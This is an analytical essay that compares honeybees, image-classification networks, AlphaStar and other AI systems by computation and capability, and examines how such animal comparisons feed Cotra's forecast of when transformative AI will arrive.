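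But a ratio of 20 understates the network's efficiency relative to the bee's, because it compares a bee that would score 55% with a network that scores 72.8%. Lee and colleagues also list older and smaller networks, including a prototypical network that scored 55.5%, almost exactly the bees' converted score. It averages the features of the examples in each category and assigns a new image to the category with the nearest average. *Regression Networks for Meta-Learning Few-Shot Classification* (2019) describes the standard layout of such a network: four layers of 64 filters, with the image halved in width and height after each. For a 32 × 32 image this takes 14 million multiplications, or 2.8 × 10⁷ FLOP, which brings the ratio back up to 700. Shor's estimate of the computation is therefore far too low for the network in the comparison, but about right for a network that does as well as a bee.

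Those two networks differ in more than the computation they use. Lee and colleagues found that, on a collection of larger images (84 × 84 pixels), ResNet-12 did no better than the standard four-layer network until they added techniques that stop a network from memorising its training images. Comparing the bee with a large, badly trained network would have made the bee look very efficient.

Networks have also become more efficient. Wibowo and colleagues tested a network that needs 149 million multiplications per image, less than a third as many as ResNet-12, on a related task in which new categories keep arriving. It averaged 66.5% accuracy, against 68.6% for ResNet-12. In *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification*, Malo, Falcão and Najman (2026) replaced the basic prototypical network's single chain of layers with seven parallel branches, which generally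 raised its accuracy while keeping the model small.

Shor's count for the network covers a single image. This makes sense if the network has already processed its labelled examples, but a bee in the maze has to look at the sample and at least some of the four discs on each visit. If the four-layer network had to process five images for each decision, it would need 1.4 × 10⁸ FLOP, and the ratio would drop to 140.

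### How much of the bee, and for how long

The five-second decision time is the weakest number in the estimate for the bee. Zhang and colleagues did not report how long the bees took to choose, but they did report that about ten bees took part and that each made about two visits during a ten-minute test, or about one visit every 30 seconds overall. The bees presumably spent part of that time drinking or outside the maze. Shor reduced the figure to five seconds and described that number as somewhat arbitrary.

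In a later experiment, described in *How honey bees make fast and accurate decisions*, MaBouDi, Marshall and colleagues (2023) trained 20 honeybees to choose between coloured discs and used video to time how long each bee hovered in front of a disc before accepting or rejecting it. They sorted these times into half-second intervals, which suggests that a single inspection takes seconds at most. A bee that had to inspect several discs might well need five seconds. If it needed only one second, the ratio would be a fifth as large.

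Shor counted only a third of the honeybee's brain, reasoning that the mushroom bodies, which contain about a third of its neurons, do most of its visual processing and learning. This leaves out too much, because signals from the eye first pass through the lamina, medulla and lobula, where much of the visual processing happens. MaBouDi and colleagues describe even a simple choice between flowers as an activity of the whole brain, and the model that best reproduced their bees' behaviour needed a second pathway alongside the mushroom bodies. Counting the whole brain would triple Shor's estimate of the bee's computation.

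The table shows how the ratio changes. Every row after the ResNet-12 row uses the four-layer network, because its accuracy is closest to the bees'.

| Assumption | Bee (FLOP) | Network (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shor's figures | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁷ | 1,000 |
| ResNet-12, counted by layer | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 10⁹ | 20 |
| Four-layer network | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2.8 × 10⁷ | 700 |
| The network processes five images | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁸ | 140 |
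| The bee takes one second | 4 × 10⁹ | 2.8 × 10⁷ | 140 |
| The bee uses its whole brain | 6.5 × 10¹⁰ | 2.8 × 10⁷ | 2,300 |
| Lowest estimate for the bee's brain | 3 × 10⁸ | 2.8 × 10⁷ | 12 |
| Highest estimate for the bee's brain | 1.8 × 10¹² | 2.8 × 10⁷ | 65,000 |

The largest uncertainty is in the brain's FLOP/s. Shor pointed out that Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain might be off by two orders of magnitude, which is not much smaller than a gap of three, and concluded that the result broadly supported Cotra's approach. That reading is generous, because with this much room for error, a hundredfold gap in either direction would also have counted as support.

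### Charging one task for a shared brain

Even if we knew exactly how much computation the mushroom bodies perform, we would not know how much a bee uses to classify a picture, because the same neurons serve other purposes. Shor thought this probably biased the comparison against bees more than any other factor, and did not know how to correct for it.

It is hard to measure how much of a bee's computation goes to recognising flowers, partly because different tasks share neurons. For example, the same edge-detecting neurons might help a bee recognise flowers, avoid branches and find its way home. If we count all the edge detection towards each task, the totals add up to more than the whole brain's computation. If we divide it equally, the share for recognising flowers depends on how many other tasks we think of. A third method is to estimate how much smaller the brain could be if recognising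 flowers were its only job. This is the fairest comparison with a network that has only one job, but we can't test the estimate directly because nobody can breed such a bee.

Shor offered a partial answer. In comparing the human visual cortex with image classifiers, Carlsmith guessed that classification takes up between 0.3% and 10% of the visual cortex. Applying those shares to Shor's figure for the bee gives between 6 × 10⁷ and 2 × 10⁹ FLOP per choice. Shor argued that even the low end left bees about an order of magnitude less efficient than the network, because they were also less accurate. This no longer holds once we count ResNet-12 correctly. At 10⁹ FLOP, the network uses half as much computation as the bee at the high end of the range and about 17 times as much at the low end. The bee still uses between 2 and 70 times as much as the four-layer network.

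Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, raised the same objection and gave examples. Bees presumably use their eyes to detect movement and judge depth, which the network never has to do. They can probably also classify a much wider range of images, such as stylised drawings, on which the network would probably fail. Another commenter recalled that bees were surprisingly narrow and poor with abstract shapes. Shor agreed with Shah, because other experiments had shown that bees can sort abstract patterns by their symmetry.

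Shah also wondered whether the bees were always trying. Perhaps a bee can recognise the right picture 90% of the time but sometimes wants to do something else, so it lands on the right one only 60% of the time. The maze results fit this idea about as well as they fit Shor's explanation that the pictures looked too small, since either would lower scores on both easy and hard tests. Zhang and colleagues also did not punish mistakes, so a bee lost little by landing on the wrong picture. Bees can trade accuracy for speed, according to *Long Term Effects of Aversive Reinforcement on Colour Discrimination Learning*, and bumblebees that chose quickly early in that experiment still did so at the end. Scores also varied widely around the 60% average. Zhang and colleagues list two bees separately, and these chose correctly 76% and 85% of the time on the last set of new pictures.

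If bees could get 90% right with four pictures, the conversion used earlier would give them about 88% with five. They would belong with the best networks on Shor's list instead of below the worst, and a fair comparison would use a much better network than the four-layer one.

Shah guessed that these considerations justified dividing the 1,000 by about 50, which gives 20. His question was slightly different from Shor's. He was estimating how much less computation a transformative AI might need than a human brain. He thought such an AI could be narrower than a person and so keep some of the image classifier's advantage over the bee. But it would probably need a fairly broad understanding of the world, so it would keep much less of that advantage.

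Shah's 20 is different from the ratio of 20 that results from counting ResNet-12's computation correctly, which makes no allowance for the bee's other tasks. Dividing that ratio by his factor of 50 as well would give 0.4, so the transformative model would need more computation than the brain. Dividing the four-layer network's ratio of 700 by 50 would give 14. Shah called his figure a wild guess, and it isn't reliable enough to show which result is closer to the truth.

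### Bee vision with under a thousand neurons

Building a circuit like a bee's that does only one job is one way to find out how small a brain for that job could be. MaBouDi and colleagues at the University of Sheffield built something close to this in 2025. Their model's simulated eye has 5,625 light sensors. These feed 625 neurons in the lamina, 250 in the medulla and 50 in the lobula, which send signals to a simulated mushroom body. The model receives each pattern as a flying bee might see it, in five overlapping views from one side to the other.

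The simulated bees learned to tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign with at least 96% accuracy when they scanned only the lower half of the pattern, but with 60% accuracy when they didn't move. They could also learn to pick out a photograph of a human face from other faces with 36 lobula neurons, but not with 16. The importance of movement suggests that a bee can partly make up for having few neurons by spending more time looking.

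The model's three visual layers have 925 neurons, about a thousandth of a honeybee's total. At the 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron used in the whole-brain estimate, they would use 1.2 × 10⁷ FLOP/s, or 6 × 10⁷ FLOP in five seconds. That is about twice what the four-layer network needs for one image, compared with 700 times for the whole brain. The program itself needs less. Most of the arithmetic in these layers is in the 156,000 connections between the lamina and the medulla, and using all of them for all five views takes about 1.6 million FLOP in total. These figures leave out the mushroom body, where the model learns which pattern brings a reward.

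This makes it more plausible that most of Shor's 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP goes to the bee's other functions and only a small part to recognising pictures. An estimate based on the model can't replace Shor's figure, though, because the model's tasks were easier. It chose between two patterns, usually after dozens of exposures to each, while the bees in the maze chose among four pictures and had to match them by category. The model also failed to distinguish patterns that differ in how lines are arranged across the picture's four quarters, which real bees can learn to do. MaBouDi and colleagues think it would need longer and more flexible scanning to put the parts of such a pattern together. Both changes would increase the computation it uses.

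### How many examples each one needs

Shor was more impressed by how quickly the bees learned than by their accuracy. They picked up the matching rule in about 80 rewarded visits and then applied it to categories without further training. Lee and colleagues trained their network on 48,000 labelled images, for more than a million views in all. The bees look hundreds or thousands of times better on sample efficiency, which is how few examples a system needs to learn.

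The 48,000 images and the 80 visits don't measure quite the same thing. By the time of the test, both the bee and the network had to match an image from a single example. The network started from random parameters and learned to see from the images, while the bees could already see and fly to flowers and learned a rule from their visits. Shor thought that the bees' background knowledge might explain their advantage. Shor also suggested that a bee's learning during its life is less like training a network than like a language model such as GPT-3 picking up a task from examples in its input, with its parameters fixed.

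The Sheffield model shows how much a network can learn before its first reward. MaBouDi and colleagues first showed it 50,000 short sequences of views taken from 100 pictures of flowers and natural scenes, with no labels or rewards. From these, its lobula neurons came to respond to edges at particular angles. It then needed only 50 to 100 rewarded or punished exposures to each pattern. A version with random connections in its visual layers couldn't learn to tell the plus sign from the multiplication sign.

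## Whether a program and an animal can be called equally capable

Bees and image-recognition networks can at least attempt similar tasks, but a honeybee and AlphaStar can't. Cotra still judged those two about equally impressive, in Alexander's paraphrase, and Alexander asked what they were equally impressive at. Answering his question requires knowing what each of them can do.

### What AlphaStar could do, and how people beat it

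In December 2018, AlphaStar won all five of its games against each of two professionals, who play as TLO and MaNa. It could see everything its own units could see, anywhere on the map, whereas a human player sees one screenful at a time. It was also faster in combat. In their second game, MaNa averaged 270 actions a minute to AlphaStar's 180, but at his fastest he was mostly switching between groups of units without giving them new orders. Korzekwa therefore measured five-second bursts during fighting. Professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute, while AlphaStar reached nearly 500 in every game it won against MaNa. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won because of its speed.

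Some players don't think this counts against AlphaStar. A professional's fingers can manage 600 actions a minute, so the limit in combat may be how long it takes to work out the right order. If so, AlphaStar was better at a large part of StarCraft skill. Korzekwa cared more about whether AI can make better decisions than people, and we learn little about that from a program that wins by being fast.

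MaNa won a game in January 2019 against a version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera around the map as people do. He kept raiding its base with a flying transport, and AlphaStar chased the transport with aircraft that can't shoot at flying targets. A single aircraft of another type could have stopped the raids. This version had trained for half as long as the ones that beat him, and Korzekwa suspected that it lost mainly because of the camera and the short training. But he couldn't rule out that the earlier versions had equally bad flaws that MaNa hadn't found.

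The version that later outranked 99.8% of players on the public server also had to use a camera. Its actions were limited, and it acted on what it saw after a delay of about 110 milliseconds. Much of its skill came from people. Vinyals and colleagues first trained it to imitate 971,000 recorded human games, after which it already rated above 84% of ranked players. They then had it play against a league of other programs, including "exploiters" trained to find weaknesses in it.

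The exploiters didn't find all of AlphaStar's weaknesses. Players who studied replays of what they believed were its public games saw it trap itself behind its own buildings, crowd its army into a bottleneck, and stick with tactics that weren't working. Korzekwa described these blunders in September 2019, before DeepMind published its final results, so the finished program may have made fewer of them. Its rating doesn't show whether it still had weaknesses that opponents could exploit, because it played anonymously and they had little chance to learn its habits. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test did not directly measure how it would cope with someone who played it repeatedly.

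### What bees can do

A honeybee can fly without any practice. Marshall and Barron (2024) note in *Are Transformers Truly Foundational for Robotics?* that it needs only about twenty minutes of flights around the hive to learn to navigate well. It then forages over several kilometres, among flowers that grow in scattered patches and don't last.

AI Impacts' list of cognitive tests on small-brained animals includes an experiment by Chittka and Geiger on whether bees find food by distance or by counting landmarks. They put up four large yellow tents, so far apart that a bee could never see more than one at a time, and trained bees to visit a feeder between the third and fourth. Then they spread the tents out, so that a feeder at the old distance stood between the second and third tents, and another, further away, stood between the third and fourth. About 80% of the bees chose the feeder at the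 old distance. The other 20% flew past the third tent, as if they had counted. When the tents stood in their original places, the bees strongly preferred the further feeder, so they weren't just choosing the closer one.

Other experiments tested whether bees can learn an abstract rule. Giurfa and colleagues used a Y-maze, in which a bee sees one pattern at the entrance and then chooses between two. Over about 60 runs, bees learned to choose the colour they had just seen. When the researchers replaced the colours with striped patterns that the bees had never seen in the maze, the bees still chose the matching one. Bees also transferred the rule from smells to colours. Across these tests they were right 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

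Bees have done about as well on several other rules:

| What the bees had to do | Correct choices | By chance |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a new shape above (or below) a line | 75% | 50% |
| Do the same when the line moves around | 70% | 50% |
| Add or subtract one, depending on colour | 65% | 50% |
| Treat an empty picture as fewer than one | 64% | 50% |

These scores are well above chance but far from reliable, and a bee may get them without having the concept the experimenters had in mind. For example, a bee that picks the empty picture might be doing something simpler than understanding zero.

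In *Spontaneous problem-solving in bumble bees*, published in Science on 4 June 2026, Akshaye Bhambore, Olli Loukola and four colleagues tested bumblebees, relatives of the honeybee, with an adaptation of a century-old experiment in which chimpanzees stacked boxes to reach a banana. Loukola calls the bee experiment an insect version of that problem in the University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science*.

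Bumblebees first learned that a blue ring on the floor meant sugar water, that a foam ball was harmless, and that they could push the ball off the ring to drink. The researchers then moved the ring to the ceiling of an arena. The ceiling was too low for the bees to fly but too high to reach from the floor, so the only way to the ring was to roll the ball underneath and climb on it. Prisco (2026), in *Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment*, reports that 75% of these bees managed it. Bees that had met only the ring, or neither object, could not.

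Bumblebees like rolling balls, however, and Loukola acknowledged in NPR's *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps and elephants* (2026) that play might explain this result. A bee that pushes a ball around for long enough may get it under the ring by accident. Further experiments tested this by hiding the ring, with the counts given in Refractor's *Bumblebees can solve problems like big-brained vertebrates*. When a barrier blocked the view of the ring from the ball's starting point, 16 of 22 bees still pushed the ball through an opening and reached the ring. In the final experiment, bees saw the ring above one of two compartments, and 23 of 30 rolled the ball into the correct one after the ring was out of sight. If every bee had guessed, a result at least that good would occur about once in 380 repetitions.

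This is good evidence that the bees were aiming for a place they couldn't see, but weaker evidence that they solved the problem without relevant experience. Bhambore says that nobody had trained them to roll the ball, but the methods in *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees* (2026) include a stage in which bees moved the ball to get at the sugar. They already knew that moving it could get them sugar, and had to discover that it could also serve as a step. In an older experiment on AI Impacts's list, bees had learned only that a blue disc meant sugar. When the disc was put under a clear sheet with a string attached, only two of 110 bees worked out for themselves that they could pull it out. The tasks differ, but the earlier experience with the ball may explain much of the difference in success.

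### Fooled in the same way

Kokotajlo argued that AlphaStar is on a level with an insect because both seem to follow heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work, instead of planning far ahead. His evidence was that people can trick both into repeating a mistake.

The classic example is a digger wasp. It drags a paralysed cricket to its burrow, leaves it at the entrance, and goes in to look around before pulling the cricket inside. The nineteenth-century naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a short distance away while the wasp was below. The wasp came out, dragged the cricket back to the entrance, and went in to look around again. Fabre repeated this about forty times with the same result. This behaviour seems similar to AlphaStar sending the wrong aircraft after MaNa's transport, but when Fabre tested wasps from another colony, they learned after two or three times to take the cricket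 straight in.

AlphaStar could not have learned in this way from one game to the next. Its parameters stay fixed while it plays, and its memory lasts for a single game. DeepMind would have had to train it further to correct a mistake that opponents had discovered. A bee, however, can learn a new rule in a few dozen visits. There is also weak evidence that bees can tell when they are likely to fail. In an experiment by Perry and Barron, bees that could leave a trial for another left hard trials about ten percentage points more often than easy ones. But they may simply have learned to associate hard-looking patterns with leaving.

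Repeating a mistake is also too common to show that two systems are equally capable. Even a thermostat does it, keeping the heating off all winter if there is a candle under it. To use mistakes as evidence, we would need to know how often each system makes them, how hard they are to provoke, and whether the system recovers. Nobody has measured these for AlphaStar and a bee in a comparable way.

The parallel also depends on bees being poor planners, which the bumblebee results make less likely. Korzekwa suggested that AlphaStar succeeded either because AI can plan ahead and balance priorities or because StarCraft requires less of this than people had assumed. If StarCraft does require these skills, AlphaStar and the bee may both be better planners than Kokotajlo suggests, but that wouldn't show that they are equally good.

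### Two weightings, two winners

Suppose we score AlphaStar and a honeybee out of 100 on three tasks. The scores are invented, but AlphaStar in fact can't do what the bee does, and the bee can't play StarCraft.

| Task | AlphaStar | Honeybee |
|---|---|---|
| Playing StarCraft | 100 | 0 |
| Finding the way home | 0 | 80 |
| Learning a new rule within a few dozen tries | 0 | 60 |

For an overall score, we have to decide how much each task counts. Someone impressed by what people find difficult might give StarCraft 60% of the weight, finding the way home 10% and learning a rule 30%. Someone who cares about surviving outdoors might swap the weights for StarCraft and finding the way home:

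| Weights (StarCraft, way home, new rule) | AlphaStar | Honeybee |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 10%, 30% | 60 | 26 |
| 10%, 60%, 30% | 10 | 66 |

Changing the weights reverses the ranking, although neither AlphaStar nor the bee has gained or lost any ability. They tie when StarCraft gets about 41% of the weight and the two bee tasks share the rest. Calling them equally capable means choosing a weight near that, which is hard to justify.

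Even if every task has the same weight, the result depends on how we list the tasks. With three tasks, the bee wins by 47 to 33. But StarCraft involves running an economy, scouting and fighting, and we could fairly list these as three tasks. AlphaStar then scores 100 on three tasks out of five and wins by 60 to 28. Listing more bee skills would put the bee ahead again.

The scores have the same problem as the weights. AlphaStar's score of 100 reflects its StarCraft rating, which compares it with human players. No similar rating exists for how well animals find their way home, so the bee's score of 80 could as easily be 20 or 100.

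We can rank two systems without weighting the tasks only when one does at least as well as the other on every task. The finished AlphaStar ranks above the version that only imitated people, because it plays StarCraft better and neither can do anything else. We can't rank AlphaStar against a bee this way, because each can do things the other can't.

Someone can still call a bee and a StarCraft program equally impressive, if they are only reporting how impressed they feel. Many people may agree, but a person who feels differently hasn't made a mistake about bees or StarCraft.

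### AlphaZero or a blackbird

The same disagreement came up when the 2019 post *On AI and Compute* matched AlphaZero to a blackbird by computation. A reader replied that blackbirds seemed vastly more impressive, and took the match as a sign that AI algorithms needed a lot of work. A blackbird can do an enormous number of things in the real world, while AlphaZero picks from a short list of legal moves. The blackbird also doesn't get millions of practice games, because a serious mistake kills it, and it seems to have common sense. The reader mentioned a raven that used its beak to carve a circle around a large piece of frozen suet it wanted, presumably without practising on thousands of earlier blocks.

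The post's author agreed that they would rather have a blackbird than AlphaZero, but disagreed that AlphaZero's millions of games counted against it. They compared training to evolution and the trained program to the grown animal. Both processes produce something well adapted through repeated blind trials. If that is right, we should compare AlphaZero's superhuman skill at board games with the blackbird's broader but below-human abilities, and ignore how each acquired them.

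The reader had already seen a difficulty with this, which is that evolution can pass on only what fits in a limited number of genes, however many animals it has tested. A blackbird therefore has to learn a great deal during its life, whereas training can adjust all of AlphaZero's parameters directly. The author was more optimistic about how much genes can carry. Neither gave a figure, and even a good one would not settle whether to count what an animal learns as part of its training or its ability.

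Part of the reader's objection wouldn't apply to AlphaStar, which has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. Many of those actions have almost the same effect, but StarCraft still clearly offers more than a short list of moves. It also runs in real time, so the game continues while the player decides, as the world does for a bird. AlphaStar is no broader than AlphaZero, though, because it can play only one game.

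Whether one superhuman skill is worth more than many modest ones depends on what you want the system for. The author pointed out that if training can produce superhuman skill at one narrow thing, the important question is which things it can do this for. AI research might be one of them, in which case a system that could do nothing else would matter much more than an artificial blackbird. Someone who wants a machine that can look after itself outdoors would prefer the blackbird.

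### Why psychologists distrust a single scale

Bees and blackbirds descend from a common ancestor that lived more than 500 million years ago, and each line has been adapting to its own way of life ever since, so there is no reason to expect a bird to do everything a bee does and more. People who put a program "at the level of" a bee usually imagine a ladder of animals, with insects near the bottom and apes near the top, but evolution didn't produce one.

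Comparative psychologists have found it hard to rank the intelligence of different species, even though two animals are much more alike than a program and an animal. In the 1980s, Euan Macphail argued that nobody had demonstrated any difference in intelligence among non-human vertebrates. He proposed the null hypothesis that there is no difference, to be kept until the evidence rules it out. If a monkey solves a problem and a goldfish doesn't, the goldfish may have failed because it couldn't see the pictures well, wasn't hungry enough, or had no good way to make the required movement. A researcher can conclude that the monkey is more intelligent only after ruling out such explanations.

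Macphail's hypothesis is hard to refute, because one can nearly always think of another reason why an animal might have underperformed. Moravec could protect his estimate of the brain in a similar way, by changing his assumption about how efficiently Kasparov used his. But Macphail was right that a score is not a direct measurement of intelligence. Shah's suggestion that the bees in the picture maze weren't always trying is the kind of explanation Macphail had in mind. The hypothesis covers only vertebrates, not bees or programs. But if it is this hard to show that a monkey is more intelligent than a goldfish, a claim that a program belongs between a bee and a mouse needs much better evidence than an impression.

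The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences* that comparisons with neural networks go wrong in ways similar to comparisons between species. Species differ in their senses, motives and bodies, so researchers can't expect to give them identical tests. Comparing programs with animals is harder still, because designers often aim to reproduce only part of a mind.

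Buckner describes two opposite errors. Anthropomorphism credits an animal or a program with human-like thought on too little evidence. Psychologists have long guarded against it with Morgan's Canon, the rule against explaining behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one would do. The opposite error is to require that an ability work as it does in humans, for example by assuming that only an animal that navigates by sight can have a mental map, when a bat might build one from echoes. He coined "anthropofabulation" for a worse version, in which people compare the animal or program with an idealised human who is always rational and never needs help. Some studies, for instance, tested children on the lap of someone they knew and chimpanzees with strangers behind a plastic screen.

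Buckner thinks it would be fair to count a child's ten minutes with a new toy as tens of thousands of examples. Critics often count such experience as one example when they contrast children with neural networks that need millions. But the child sees the toy from many angles, and Buckner cites evidence that human vision takes in about 10 to 12 images a second, which comes to 6,000 or 7,000 in ten minutes. The brain also replays experiences during sleep. By the same reasoning, each of a bee's 80 visits to the picture maze gave it many views, so its advantage over the image network in learning speed is smaller than a count of visits suggests.

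His warning also applies to complaints about AlphaStar's blunders, since people make foolish mistakes too. But this complaint is still fair, because professionals do meet the standard it sets. Korzekwa notes that they do not win tournaments by getting an opponent to make the same obvious mistake over and over. The complaint shows that AlphaStar falls short of the best players in this respect, but this is far from showing that it resembles an insect.

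### Tests that programs and animals can both take

If programs and animals are hard to compare because they do different things, one remedy is to give them the same tasks. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) recommend that AI researchers borrow the methods of animal psychology. They warn that tests designed for people can make a program look more or less capable than it is.

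The main attempt to compare the abilities of programs and animals is Animal-AI, a simulated three-dimensional world where a program controls a simple agent that looks for food. Its designers took the tasks from experiments on animals, such as tests of whether an animal keeps looking for food that has gone out of sight. In 2019 they ran a competition, the Animal-AI Olympics, with tests in ten categories. Entrants did not know the tests in advance, so they couldn't train a program for each one and had to aim for general ability.

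*Articulated Animal AI* (2024) reports that even the best programs were significantly worse than a human child in seven of the ten categories. The exceptions were retrieving food, internal modelling and judging quantities. Separate results for each ability are more informative than a single overall comparison with a child, because readers can decide which abilities they care about.

Language models have since taken the same tests. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024) put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in control of the agent, with a prompt that explained the environment and the possible actions. Each model made three attempts at each of 40 tasks, four from each of ten levels. In an earlier study, 59 children aged six to ten had done the same 40 tasks, so the results can be compared directly. The children did better. Much stronger models have come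 out since these three were released in 2024, so the result is weak evidence of what AI can do now.

Equal scores would still not prove that two systems have the same ability. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models on psychology experiments, ten times per task, through an ordinary web browser with the same pictures and controls that human participants use. The researchers checked whether a model finished each experiment and whether its answers had the patterns, or "signatures", typical of people. For example, people are slower to name the colour of the ink when the word spells a different colour. The researchers found that a model could finish an experiment without reproducing its signatures. A program that matched a bee's 75% on the above-and-below test might also reach that score in a completely different way.

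Animal-AI also leaves out much of what an animal's brain is for. The agent slides around without legs or wings to coordinate, which is why *Articulated Animal AI* proposes one with limbs. Food only adds to a score, so an agent that fails a test doesn't starve, and it never has to choose between eating and avoiding a predator. Much of the difficulty for a bee comes from doing everything at once, in wind and changing light, with a body that wears out. A test that isolates one ability removes these combined demands, which makes comparison possible.

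Training AlphaStar to take the tests wouldn't settle the original comparison either. Its network takes in lists of StarCraft units and outputs StarCraft orders, so it can't control an agent in another world without new inputs, new outputs and new training. If DeepMind made those changes, the resulting program would no longer be the one Cotra compared with a bee.

### A bee against a robot

Robots do have bodies, and both robots and bees have to navigate. Marshall and Barron compare the honeybee with robots controlled by transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They argue that the bee navigates more reliably with a tiny fraction of the resources. Its brain has fewer than 960,000 neurons and, judging by a map of the fruit fly's brain, fewer than 500 million synapses. The language models they mention have between 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, at least 16 times the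 bee's number of synapses.

Using a count of 500 million synapses for the bee, instead of the billion used elsewhere, lowers the estimate of its computation only slightly, from 1.3 × 10¹⁰ to about 1.15 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, because most of the estimate comes from the neurons.

The gap in computation is smaller than their description might suggest. At two FLOP per parameter, one forward pass takes 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP for the smallest of these models and 8 × 10¹¹ for the largest. If a robot needed ten passes a second, the smallest would use about as much computation as 12 honeybees and the largest about as much as 600. A robot might need more, since it also has to process camera images and may need several passes for one movement. With the high estimate for the bee's brain, 1.1 × 10¹² FLOP/s, the smallest model would use less computation than one honeybee.

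Marshall and Barron attribute the bee's efficiency to the structure of its brain. A transformer starts as many copies of the same general-purpose block and has to learn everything from data. A bee's brain has separate parts for separate jobs, and each takes advantage of some regularity in the world. For example, one part detects the pattern of polarised light around the sun and passes it to a circuit that tracks which way the bee is facing. The bee doesn't have to learn any of this because, as they put it, evolution has already "pre-trained" animal brains over 600 million years.

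This weakens their contrast between the bee's twenty minutes of practice flights and a transformer's long training. The bee's twenty minutes come after its evolutionary training, while the transformer's training time covers learning nearly everything it knows. A fairer comparison would be between the bee's twenty minutes and the time a trained model needs to adapt to a new building.

Navigation is also the bee's speciality, whereas a large language model can translate a letter or explain a joke, and most of its parameters are presumably there for such tasks. A robot that only had to navigate could use a much smaller network. Marshall and Barron mention object-detection networks with 10 to 80 million parameters, fewer than a bee has synapses. Their comparison is therefore good evidence that general-purpose transformers are an inefficient way to navigate, but not that bees use computation more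 efficiently than artificial networks in general.

They also have a stake in the question. Marshall is a founder and shareholder of Opteran Technologies, which develops robot software inspired by insect brains, and Barron is an unpaid adviser to the company. They declare these ties in the article. The ties are a reason to check which tasks and models they chose to compare, though they don't make the figures wrong.

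## Using animal comparisons to forecast AI

Cotra's forecast starts from the size of a transformative model, meaning the computation it would do per second while running. Comparing AlphaStar to the honeybee helped her choose this size. She then derives the cost of training and the date from the size and from assumptions unrelated to animals, so an error in the comparison would affect the forecast only to the extent that the date depends on the size.

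### Choosing 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

Cotra estimated that the transformative model would use 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. Her adviser Paul Christiano had briefly compared human technologies with their natural counterparts. He found that the human versions tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Cotra thought a brain's FLOP/s was closer to energy use than to manufacturing cost, so she started from the middle of the energy range, a factor of 100. She cut this to ten because the model could be narrower than a brain.

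The penalty applied only to the technology of 2020. Cotra told Filan that human designs keep improving, and that a tiny fraction of humanity had worked on cameras for about a hundred years, far less time than eyes had to evolve.

This reasoning gives a penalty of ten without using animal comparisons, and the bee served mainly as a check on the result. Cotra wrote that her framework implied that the AI models of 2020 should be much less capable than mice and "only somewhat more capable than bees", which did not seem obviously wrong to her. If models of that size had been very bad at everything bees do, she would have had a reason to raise the penalty. But the check is so loose that a penalty of one or a hundred would probably have passed it too.

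In a second argument, Cotra used animals to explain why no AI in 2020 could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She guessed that this would take a model bigger than a bee's brain but smaller than a mouse's, because there is solid evidence that mice learn complex behaviours and more ambiguous evidence for smaller animals. She estimated that such a model would cost $200 million to train, which nobody had a good reason to spend, so the failure did not show that the method was hopeless. She admitted that the behaviours she had seen mice learn were simpler than a video game.

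### From a size to a date

To estimate the model's training compute, Cotra first estimated how many parameters it would have. Common networks use 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass. She assumed that 0.1 to 10 passes a second would be enough, since people speak two or three words a second and react in about a quarter of a second. She chose about 30 FLOP/s per parameter, so a model that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

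A network with more parameters needs more examples to learn from. Cotra's formula, with the central values she used in the video-game estimate, is:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × horizon in seconds × 1,700 × parameters^0.8

The horizon is how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A language model that guesses the next word finds out at once, but a model that runs a company might have to wait years. For the transformative model, the formula gives:

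10¹⁶ × horizon × 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 = 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP × horizon

Cotra considered horizons from one second to 32 years, a range of a billion, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. She also considered three other ways to estimate training compute and gave each hypothesis a weight:

| Hypothesis | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| As much as a human brain does while growing up, with adjustments | 10²⁸ | 5% |
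| Brain-like network, horizon of seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-like network, horizon of hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-like network, horizon of months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| As much as all animal brains did during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | | 10% |

The medians for the brain-like networks are somewhat lower than the formula gives with single central values, because Cotra combined ranges of values. The three brain-like hypotheses and the genome hypothesis, which together carry 75% of the weight, all use the figure of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

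The last step converts computation into money. According to the 2022 Astral Codex Ten review, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so a training run of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP would have cost 300 quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years and better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two or three years. By 2044 these trends would cut the cost to about $500 billion. She also expected the largest training budget to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP, making the run affordable in the mid-2040s. The hypotheses that require more computation raise the overall median to 2052. Epoch AI reports that Cotra rounded this to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

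### How far a bee can move the date

In *How does bee learning compare with machine learning*, Shor applied the bee study's factor of 1,000 to this model. If a network needs a thousandth of a bee's computation for the same task, perhaps a transformative model needs a thousandth of a human brain's. That gives 10¹² FLOP/s, a ten-thousandth of Cotra's figure. This moved the median forecast from about 2050 to about 2035.

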